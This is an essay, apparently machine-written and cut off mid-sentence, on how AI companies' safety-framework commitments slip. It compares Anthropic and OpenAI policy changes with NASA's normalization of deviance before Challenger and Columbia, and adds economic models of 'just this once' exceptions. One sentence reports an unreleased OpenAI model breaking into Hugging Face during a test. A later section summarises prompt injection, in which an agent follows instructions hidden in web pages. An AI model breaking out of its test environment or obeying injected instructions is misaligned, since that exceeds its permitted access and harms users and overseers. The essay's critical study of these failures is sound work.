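# Incremental release and the "just this once" exception: how small safety compromises accumulate in AI development

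## What safety rules AI companies set themselves, and how a rule gives way

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish rules about what they will test and protect before they train, use or release a new model. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under that promise and reported, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), that it had finished one set of tests three days late. A new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months. On one reading, this was a sensible correction after a year's practice had shown that the old deadline made staff rush their testing. On another, Anthropic missed its own deadline by three days and then extended the interval by three months.

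Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk and said its teams had spent the extra days improving the tests. In later cases the steps are bigger and the facts more disputed, but most can still be read both ways.

### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model roughly as capable as any that exists at the time. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text and other data, then refine it with further training. This can include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The company then usually deploys the model internally, where its staff and systems use it for work such as writing code, often before any customer has seen it. After releasing the model to the public, the company may issue an improved version under nearly the same name, distil the model into a smaller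 and cheaper one, connect it to new tools, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Any of these updates can change what the model can do, even though nobody has built a new model from scratch.

Before a model is released, thieves may steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or it may take harmful actions its developers never intended. Once it is public, people may misuse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore lists different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, beginning with closed-off computing environments for models still in development. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not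 running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

### If a model can do this, the company must do that

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities require which protections. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Such frameworks center on conditional promises, also called if-then commitments.

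Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) includes a rule on weapons. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place before it releases the model. A level of dangerous ability that triggers such a requirement is called a capability threshold. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. Here they are defences against persistent attempts at misuse, and security good enough to stop most criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

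These rules have affected what companies do. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that it had activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what would be adequate. In August 2026, a significant share of OpenAI's work on a model named Astra was on hold after early evidence that the model might have Critical capability in cyberattack. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

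Companies run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and fixes in advance the scores that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. It may follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help. A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore try to get the best performance a determined attacker could get, which is called elicitation, for example by using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. Even then, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company reports the results at release in a system card, also called a model card.

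Tests do not always show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and even a threshold that looks exact may leave a wide range of results that somebody has to judge. Anthropic said that by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing quick tests is weak evidence that the risk is high. Slower studies, including a trial in a working laboratory, also gave ambiguous results, and they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

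### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The companies began writing these documents voluntarily. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's first framework followed on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind adopted a similar one within months. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such frameworks. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still choose most of what goes into it. Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" in the July 2026 version.

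The companies themselves decide whether they have met their own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The 2024 policy required them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before acting on a decision to go ahead. In October 2024 the officer's post passed from the chief technology officer to the chief science officer, both co-founders, so each person responsible for applying the safety policy also held a senior role in building the models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

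Someone must also decide what an unclear rule means. OpenAI's advisory group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a given model. Anthropic's 2024 policy says the company will follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Those two executives also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve under the 2026 version.

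Brittney Gallagher, who writes about the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, objects to this arrangement in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She says the party with the most to gain from a release defines what is safe enough and then judges whether it has met that standard. She grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, since they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep up.

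### Four ways a rule gives way

An if-then rule can fail in four ways. A company can class the release as outside the rule, cut the test short or skip it, interpret the rule so narrowly that the release complies, or rewrite the rule while the decision is pending. Gallagher sorts these more coarsely into evading, ignoring and changing the rules, and counts as evasion both a dispute over OpenAI's wording and a Google update that the company said its earlier tests already covered. These two cases are better kept apart because they need different remedies. Clearer wording does little when a model is never put through the test.

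Companies update their models constantly and a full evaluation can take weeks, so they have to draw some line between large and small releases. Anthropic's 2024 policy required comprehensive tests only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. One way to qualify was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. But a company has to estimate how much more capable an update is before it runs the tests that would measure this. Several updates that each fall below the line can also add up to a large one.

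Anthropic's calendar rule was its backstop against the accumulation of small changes. The 2023 policy, as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes it, called for evaluation every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Anthropic missed that deadline by three days and then extended the interval to six months. The change was somewhat more than a doubling. One commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the old rule required a round of tests to end within three months of the end of the last. Under the new one, six months of improvements trigger the tests, which should "ideally" finish within about another month. The commenter found this very reasonable, since nobody knows beforehand how long thorough tests will take. The post's criticism was that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely"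 whether the six months were up, with no deadline for checking.

Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists three shortfalls in its review besides the late tests. Some evaluations, for example, had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic wrote that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But an employee who had worked on the policy wrote on LessWrong that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the answer. That is a fair defence of an incomplete test as long as the models stay far from the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of them,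 the threshold for AI systems that can do AI research.

Another item concerned the 2023 policy's threshold for autonomous action, which was 50% success on tasks listed in an appendix. Anthropic had since tested its models on different tasks without amending the policy, and it conceded that one could read the old text as requiring an amendment. Critics in the LessWrong discussion went further and accused the company of quietly downgrading the threshold to a warning sign. Another participant then found that the appendix presented its five tasks as examples and placeholders, which Anthropic expected to change substantially, and the critic who had made the charge withdrew it. An apparent evasion may turn out to be something the text always allowed, and in this case it took a close comparison of several documents to settle the point.

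The last item on the list led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. The old policy required it to test with a safety margin, a factor of six in scale, between the current model and the threshold. Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and it explained that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. Under the new policy, informal estimates are enough. The case for this change is strong, since a company gains nothing by promising a measurement it cannot make. But Anthropic also concluded more broadly from the review that its policies needed "more flexibility". A member of the nonprofit SaferAI objected in the same LessWrong thread that a policy should become more specific as it matures. Others replied that the new text was more specific about which attackers the company had to defend against.

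Revisions can also tighten a rule. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because the old one no longer fitted its models. A month later, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that any frontier training run using reinforcement learning should continue only if it has structured safety documentation.

### Exceptions, waivers, breaches and revisions

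Suppose a company's rule is that a certain test must finish before release, and on launch day the test needs another week. If managers release the model anyway, they have made an exception, because the rule as ordinarily understood required them to wait. The exception is a waiver if someone with the authority to approve it records the reason and signs off. If nobody had that authority, or nobody noticed that the test was unfinished, the exception is a breach, which may be accidental or deliberate. If the company instead amends the rule so that the test may finish after release, that is a revision, and it applies to every later launch too.

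Anthropic described its three-day overrun as a breach, and a revision followed. The overrun would have been a waiver if the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it beforehand, under a clause that allowed this, and written down why. The 2024 policy contains something close to a waiver for a different situation. If a model needs stronger safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place at once, the chief executive and the officer may approve quicker or simpler measures that give the same level of assurance. They must share the plan with the board and the trust.

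Outsiders can check some of these events much more easily than others. A waiver leaves a record with a name on it. A breach may leave no record unless somebody reports it, as Anthropic did here. A narrow interpretation is even harder to trace, because a company that believes its release complies has no exception to record. Revisions are usually public, and Anthropic keeps a log of its own revisions, but a revision changes what counts as a breach from then on. For example, a round of tests that ended three months and three days after the previous one would have been early under the October 2024 policy.

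## How organisations come to treat a broken rule as normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a pair of rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. NASA had known since 1981 that hot gas was damaging these seals in flight. Its managers and the engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, agreed before one launch after another that the shuttle could fly.

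The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent some nine years working out how they came to agree. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept as normal what its own standards once ruled out. AI companies keep private most of the records that would show such a process. NASA's became public after the accident, and Vaughan says in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that she drew on more than 200,000 documents from the agency and its contractors. Outsiders can therefore follow the process in the shuttle case one decision at a time.

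### How the limit moved

Each joint in the space shuttle's boosters had a primary O-ring, a backup ring behind it, and putty in front to keep hot gas away from both. According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the readiness review before the third flight.

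Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, considers this first acceptance the critical decision. Engineers had expected no damage, but when they found some, they judged it tolerable, partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first failed. That decision set a precedent for accepting later damage.

Thiokol and NASA staff kept trusting the second ring after the evidence no longer supported it. A pressure test in 1977 had shown that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, which meant the joint broke a rule that critical systems must be able to survive a failure. Headquarters waived that rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Staff at both organisations went on citing the second ring as a backup in later reviews.

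When two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, Thiokol gave NASA an engineering reason to accept the damage. It calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA relied on that margin of about five percent when it approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

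Safe flights then seemed to confirm the analysis. Most came back with no damage to the joints, and when there was damage, engineers usually found a local cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and corrected it. Even an increase in damage could look reassuring. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the seals for leaks, since putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure. The higher pressure also made holes in the putty, which let gas through to the rings in flight. In one type of joint, the share of flights with damage or leakage rose from 12% to 56% and then, after a further increase in pressure, to 88%. The engineers knew about this side effect but accepted some erosion if it meant the ring was properly seated. In Vaughan's account, they therefore took frequent erosion as a sign that the joint was working as they had predicted.

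In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told NASA that cold made such leaks more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the 18-page analysis reached the top-level review, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature. On a flight that April, a primary ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches. This was nearly twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the ring would seal. The secondary ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, later agreed when a member of the Rogers Commission suggested that NASA had raised its limit in this case as the damage grew.

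In July 1985 Mulloy responded to the April damage by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal notice that a problem must be solved, or shown not to threaten the coming flight, before launch. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, and the commission counted six waivers in a row before Challenger. Mulloy had the authority both to impose the constraint and to waive it, and NASA's senior managers apparently did not know it existed.

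There was no record of a waiver for Challenger itself. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked it closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called that entry a mistake and said he had still regarded the constraint as in force and had waived it. The constraint applied to the joint at the rocket's nozzle, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments of the rocket's casing. This type of joint had eroded before and had no constraint of its own.

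The night before the launch, with a very cold morning forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the joints that leaked on a January 1985 flight. Some of their own charts weakened their case, including one that showed damage at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the analysis, and four Thiokol managers overruled their engineers. By then, as Vaughan points out, NASA was demanding the same quantitative proof for stopping a launch as for approving one. Numbers supporting the engineers did exist, as all four earlier flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. But that night the managers compared only the flights with damage, and those flights alone show no pattern with temperature.

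### The safety factor of three

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected one of the arguments for flying. Gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Officials said this gave them "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a new bridge that cracks under its expected load. Even if the crack goes only a third of the way through a beam, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the designers meant it not to crack at all. Engineers include a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they cannot foresee, but NASA was using the term to describe how much unforeseen damage the rings had survived so far.

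The formula used to predict the erosion had a similar weakness. It came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material, with some points at twice the value on the curve and others at half. Erosion of twice the prediction would therefore have been unsurprising, even if everything else in the formula had been right.

Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for the shuttle's main engines in the same way. To approve a part for a given running time, NASA had at first wanted two samples to run for twice that long without failing, and the US aviation regulator counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Then a blade cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The old rule would have set the limit at about half that, but NASA set it at 1,375 seconds. It also argued that a blade had failed only if it broke right through, so cracks became a matter for maintenance crews.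 Feynman granted that this might be true, and all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

### Nobody thought they were breaking a rule

Vaughan had picked the case expecting to find misconduct. "It looked like you had amoral, calculating managers," she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives, she found that NASA had consistently followed a decision procedure. She examined the three most controversial apparent violations and concluded that all of them complied with NASA's rules. In an interview in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says, for example, that members of the commission took "waiving" a requirement to mean recklessly ignoring it, when it was a formal process.

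At least one of the commission's findings is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's statement that nobody violated any rule. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the managers one level above Mulloy's centre, and this one apparently never was. Her main finding can still hold, because the crucial decisions to accept damage were made in formal reviews where the evidence of erosion was presented. The Thiokol engineers who objected on the night before the launch had themselves recommended flying in the preceding years.

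She gives three reasons why the accepted limit could keep moving even under strict procedures. The first is that everybody expected problems. The shuttle was a new design that needed repairs after each flight, and NASA's paperwork was full of phrases like "acceptable risk", so a damaged seal did not stand out.

Money and schedules also influenced what staff considered reasonable. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a space bus that would largely pay for itself, and after four flights it declared the vehicle "operational". As long as the booster team had numbers showing that the seals would hold, it could not interrupt the schedule to find out why they were eroding. Vaughan thinks this pressure affected engineers as much as managers, mostly without anyone having to mention it. Following every procedure also reassured people that their conclusion was sound.

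Finally, reviewers outside the team could not see what the team saw. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials relied on summaries and could challenge only what was in them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can occur without anyone hiding anything. Similarly, a company board that reads a two-page summary of a model's safety tests depends on the people who wrote it.

If she is right, checking for broken rules is a poor way to detect this kind of failure. NASA authorised its waivers and held its reviews, so an inspector could have found nearly every procedure followed even as the amount of damage NASA accepted went up.

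### The foam strikes before Columbia

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Sixteen days later, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got into the wing through the hole the foam had made.

The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, just as it had not allowed for eroded seals, but NASA had kept flying despite them for years. The Washington Times (2003) reported that investigators had found foam had come off the bipod, the strut assembly joining the tank to the shuttle's nose, on at least seven of 70 filmed launches. A week earlier NASA's administrator had said the agency knew of four cases in which such foam hit a shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume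 I* (2003), staff filed the strikes under "in-family", a category for problems that fell within past experience. NASA had introduced that label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant that familiar ones got less, however dangerous they were.

The last warning came in October 2002, when a large piece of bipod foam damaged part of a booster. Managers had classed each earlier loss of bipod foam as an in-flight anomaly, but they gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. They set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch. Delaying a launch would have threatened the February 2004 delivery of a section of the International Space Station. When engineers saw film of the foam hitting Columbia and asked for satellite pictures of the wing, managers refused, having decided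 that repairs could wait until after landing.

Before Challenger, booster engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos, but the board found no such series about foam. By 2003 NASA had largely stopped regarding the foam strikes as a danger. It gave engineers an authority over technical requirements separate from the shuttle programme's managers only after the Columbia accident.

Columbia is good evidence that the pattern can return in an organisation that has studied its own failure, but it is not an independent test of the theory. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) says that she joined the investigation, wrote a chapter of its report, and had predicted another accident in her 1996 book. That prediction alone is weak evidence, because engineers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, which makes at least one loss in 100 flights more likely than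 not whatever the agency's culture. The downgraded warning of October 2002 is stronger evidence, because it closely matches the earlier case and does not depend on anybody's theory.

### Drift without a decision

NASA's staff met, looked at the damage and formally accepted it. Work can also move away from a rule without a meeting. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how by picturing people at work inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and there is an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first edge, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both move the work towards the third edge, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

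Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a similar process in an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Over the preceding years, each unit had adapted the written procedures to suit its own work. The helicopter crews used a different radio frequency from the fighters. These adaptations worked well enough while the units had little to do with each other, but failed when each had to rely on the others following the written rules. Snook called this practical drift. Because it leaves the written rule unchanged, someone who checks only for revisions and waivers will miss it.

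### What experiments add

Laboratory studies can help test whether a gradual change or a lucky escape makes people more tolerant of risk, because researchers can vary one thing at a time. Accident histories cannot show this, since nobody can rerun the events with one factor changed.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of an imaginary unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. Participants read one of three endings: the mission succeeded, it failed because of an unexamined flaw, or the same flaw appeared but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. The third ending is a near miss, an event that could have ended in serious harm but by luck did not. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful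 one and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another task, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more likely to drive, even though the stated chance of failure was the same.

*When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, reports four laboratory studies of whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows gradually. Participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money in a jar. Approving a high estimate earned them more, but they risked a fine if caught approving an exaggerated one. Over 16 rounds the estimates rose to a suspicious level, in small steps for one group and in a single jump for the other. The group that saw small steps was about twice as likely to approve the inflated estimates. Harvard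 revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an inquiry concluded that she had manipulated data in four other papers, which she denies. The 2009 result therefore deserves less weight until other researchers have repeated it.

*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues, reports four multi-round studies of people's own cheating. Participants whose temptations grew from round to round cheated more than those who suddenly faced a large one. The researchers attributed the difference to the excuses people made for themselves along the way. Encouraging people to focus on avoiding mistakes weakened the effect.

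How much of this carries over to companies is uncertain. The participants worked for about an hour, for small sums, with no colleagues to object and no record that anyone would read later. A company's reviewers, lawyers and reputation may slow the slide into rule-breaking, though its deadlines and salaries may speed it up. The two studies of gradual misconduct are also limited because they are about dishonesty, whereas Vaughan's engineers believed they were doing the job properly. Dillon and Tinsley's result is closer to the shuttle case because nobody cheats, some participants worked for NASA, and the error is giving a manager credit for good luck.

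### Three objections

Hindsight makes warnings look obvious. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette for this reason. A player of Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill him, the board replied, while NASA's staff judged one flight at a time and thought each decision correct. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by first reading documents written before the Challenger accident and only then interviewing people. Some of those documents show that the danger was visible at the time. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". His warning does not prove that a reasonable manager would have grounded the shuttle.

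A harder problem is that researchers choose these cases because they ended badly. Many organisations must have accepted some unexpected wear, been right to do so, and never been studied. The shuttle's own history partly addresses this problem because it includes comparisons. Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's engines had also weakened, though the engines never caused an accident, so standards do slip without a disaster following. NASA also stopped flying, sometimes for months, over faults such as damaged wiring that clearly could lead to the loss of a shuttle. These case studies show how a failure can develop, but not how often relaxed limits lead to harm.

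The last complaint is that the label fits any change one dislikes. Vaughan has encouraged broad use of it, saying in an interview with Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the idea "applies across the board", from NASA down to families. But if every relaxed rule counts as normalized deviance, the term explains nothing. The shuttle suggests a narrower use, for cases where people relax a standard that was written down beforehand, mainly because no harm has occurred so far. Engineers learned something when they changed the shape and coating of the turbine blades and the cracking stopped, but NASA only renamed the result when it decided that a crack no longer counted as a failure. Anthropic's move from three-monthly to six-monthly evaluations does fairly well on this test, since the company's reason was that the old deadline rushed the testers. It would have repeated NASA's mistake if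 it had argued that the three-month interval was unnecessary because nothing had gone wrong.

### Rehberger on AI products

In late 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. He describes a growing reliance on the output of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, especially in agents that can act on a user's behalf. These models do not follow instructions reliably, and they are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Even so, more and more products let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or stop requiring human approval. Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful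 attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Feynman objected to this reasoning, and it may be even weaker here because attackers, unlike O-rings, look for the conditions in which a system will fail. A year without a serious attack may mean only that no competent attacker has yet had a reason to try.

Willison added that there had so far been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and he wondered whether anyone would care before there was one. The absence of such a case would be expected if Rehberger is right and the accident is still to come, but also if the risk is smaller than he thinks.

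Rehberger's essay makes a persuasive argument about a way of thinking, but it offers much less evidence about decisions inside any particular company. That would take records like Thiokol's charts and Mulloy's waivers. Some products may never have had a stricter rule to relax. A firm that lets an agent act without approval from the first day may be reckless, but it has not drifted from an earlier rule. Rehberger also writes mainly about the security of products that customers use. Whether a company has weakened the pre-release tests in its own safety framework is a separate question, which needs evidence of what the framework required, what the company did, and the reason it gave.

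## Why each single exception looks worth making

Thiokol's engineers mostly believed they were following NASA's rules. But a manager can know that a release would break a rule, agree that the rule is a good one, and still decide to go ahead. Going ahead can seem the better choice to a manager who looks only at that release, so the decision need not be dishonest or careless.

### "Just this once"

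Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *How Will You Measure Your Life?* (2010) that people reason about right and wrong the way his students learned to judge investments in finance classes. The students learned to weigh marginal costs and revenues, meaning what an investment adds to the company's totals, and to ignore money already spent. In the same way, people accept a general rule, then notice that one exception in their particular circumstances would cost very little. Because the cost of a single exception "always seems alluringly low", Christensen wrote, they never look at where the exception leads.

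His example was a basketball game. At 16 he had promised God never to play on a Sunday. Years later his Oxford University team reached the final of a national tournament, which fell on a Sunday, and his teammates begged him to break the rule this one time. He refused. It was only one Sunday out of several thousand, but he came to see the decision as one of the most important of his life. If he had played, he thought, he would have done it "over and over", because extenuating circumstances kept arising. He concluded that it is easier to keep a principle 100% of the time than 98%. Christensen, Allworth and Dillon (2012), in a book with the same title, added that once you have justified crossing a boundary, nothing stops you from crossing it again.

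Christensen thought companies went wrong in the same way. Nobody at General Motors or Ford ever proposed a plan to bankrupt the company, he told the Harvard Gazette (2012), but many sensible decisions added up to a result nobody wanted.

This is weak evidence, because Christensen could not know what he would have done on later Sundays, and his rule was unusually easy to keep. Anyone can tell whether it is Sunday, and missing a basketball game harms nobody. A deadline for safety tests can be badly chosen, so that meeting it does some damage, as Anthropic said of its three-month interval. Whether keeping a rule 100% of the time is easier than keeping it 98% of the time depends on why one exception should make the next more likely.

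### When the plan and the moment disagree

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan beforehand but no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. The committee that awarded Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott the 2004 economics Nobel Prize described this problem as the key insight of their 1977 paper.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the best thing the government can do. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. The government makes the best choice available at every point and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

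In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises because other people act on what they expect the government to do. They stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their government correctly counts every future effect of each decision.

Suppose a company requires models to finish testing before release, but its product teams know that no manager will hold back a finished model over one unfinished test. The teams then have less reason to leave time for the test, and more models will reach launch with tests unfinished. Each time, the manager may be right that a delay isn't worthwhile, but these exceptions are also why the next model reaches launch with its tests unfinished.

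Short-sightedness can produce exceptions too. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models people who give extra weight to the present, a tendency now called present bias. Such a person plans this year to start saving next year, but prefers to put it off again when next year arrives. In Laibson's formula, a benefit today has a weight of 1, and a benefit *t* periods from now has a weight of β × δ^*t*. Here δ is an ordinary discount for waiting, close to 1, and β is the bias, which lowers the weight of all future benefits. With Laibson's illustrative values of 0.6 for β and 0.99 for δ, the weight drops from 1 today to 0.594 in the next period, and then only to 0.588 in the one after.

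Suppose a company gains 10 units now and loses 15 later by releasing a model before its tests are finished. Ignore δ, and give all future gains and losses a weight of 0.6.

| When the company decides | Weighted gain | Weighted cost | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On launch day | 10 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | Release early |
| Months before | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | Wait for the tests |

The company's sincere preference changed from waiting to releasing between the day it wrote the rule and the day it could release, although nobody learned anything new in that time. With these numbers, the preference reverses for any exception that gains between 9 and 15. An exception that gains more than 15 is worth making by either calculation, and a good rule would allow it.

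Most of the evidence for present bias comes from experiments on animals and individual people, so it doesn't directly show that companies behave the same way. But a bonus tied to this quarter's launch could lead a company's managers to favor short-term rewards in much the same way.

Another, simpler explanation is that much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. If a company bears only 60% of that harm, it will compare 10 with 9 on launch day and release early. But it would have made the same comparison months before, so it has no reason to write a strict rule except to look responsible. When a company writes a strict rule in good faith and then breaks it without having learned anything new, present bias is a better explanation. The distinction matters for the remedy, because people who know they are biased may welcome limits on themselves. Laibson's savers, for example,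 deliberately put money where they cannot easily get at it.

### Why a clear line lasts longer

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed an explanation of how one lapse leads to the next, and *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) turned it into a mathematical model. People do not know exactly how much willpower they have, so they judge it by what they did last time. A dieter who accepts one dessert has less reason to expect to refuse later ones. Each choice therefore becomes a precedent, and the fear of setting a bad one helps people resist.

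This effect can reverse the manager's decision in the example above. Suppose the manager believes that making the exception today means making it again at the next launch. The two gains are now worth 10 + 6 = 16 and the two costs 9 + 9 = 18, so the manager prefers to wait, despite being as biased towards the present as before.

This works only if the manager believes that the two choices go together. That is hard to deny when the rule is clear, such as one requiring a test to finish before the release date. But if the rule calls for judgement, as Anthropic's did in 2024 when it applied only to models that were "notably more capable", the manager can easily decide that this model is a special case and sets no precedent, which returns the comparison to 10 against 9.

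Excuses play the same role in Bénabou and Tirole's model. After a lapse, people ask whether they were weak or the circumstances were unusual. They no longer remember their motives exactly, so a plausible excuse can keep them from seeing the lapse as a sign of weakness. People in the model show more restraint when they are more likely to be reminded of past lapses, which is a reason for companies to record why they granted each waiver.

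Ainslie thinks Laibson's formula is too simple for this purpose. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he argues that a good theory has to explain how people resist a temptation while giving it their full attention. He says the smooth curve Laibson started from explains this better than the simplified version, but admits that with the smooth curve, a person's past incentives are no longer enough to predict what they will choose.

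Clear lines can also do harm. Some people in Bénabou and Tirole's model are so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they follow a rule even when it does them no good. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which about a quarter of participants chose a luxury, such as a massage, over a cash prize worth at least as much. These participants said they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something like rent. An AI company could be too rigid in the same way if it held back an urgent security fix until it had finished a full round of safety tests.

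The case for a clear line is strongest where a wrong exception does much more damage than an unnecessary delay. It rests on research about individuals, which may not apply to companies, because the manager who granted one exception may have left by the time of the next.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each exception has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through 50 exceptions without harm is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. The chance of at least one serious harm is the remainder:

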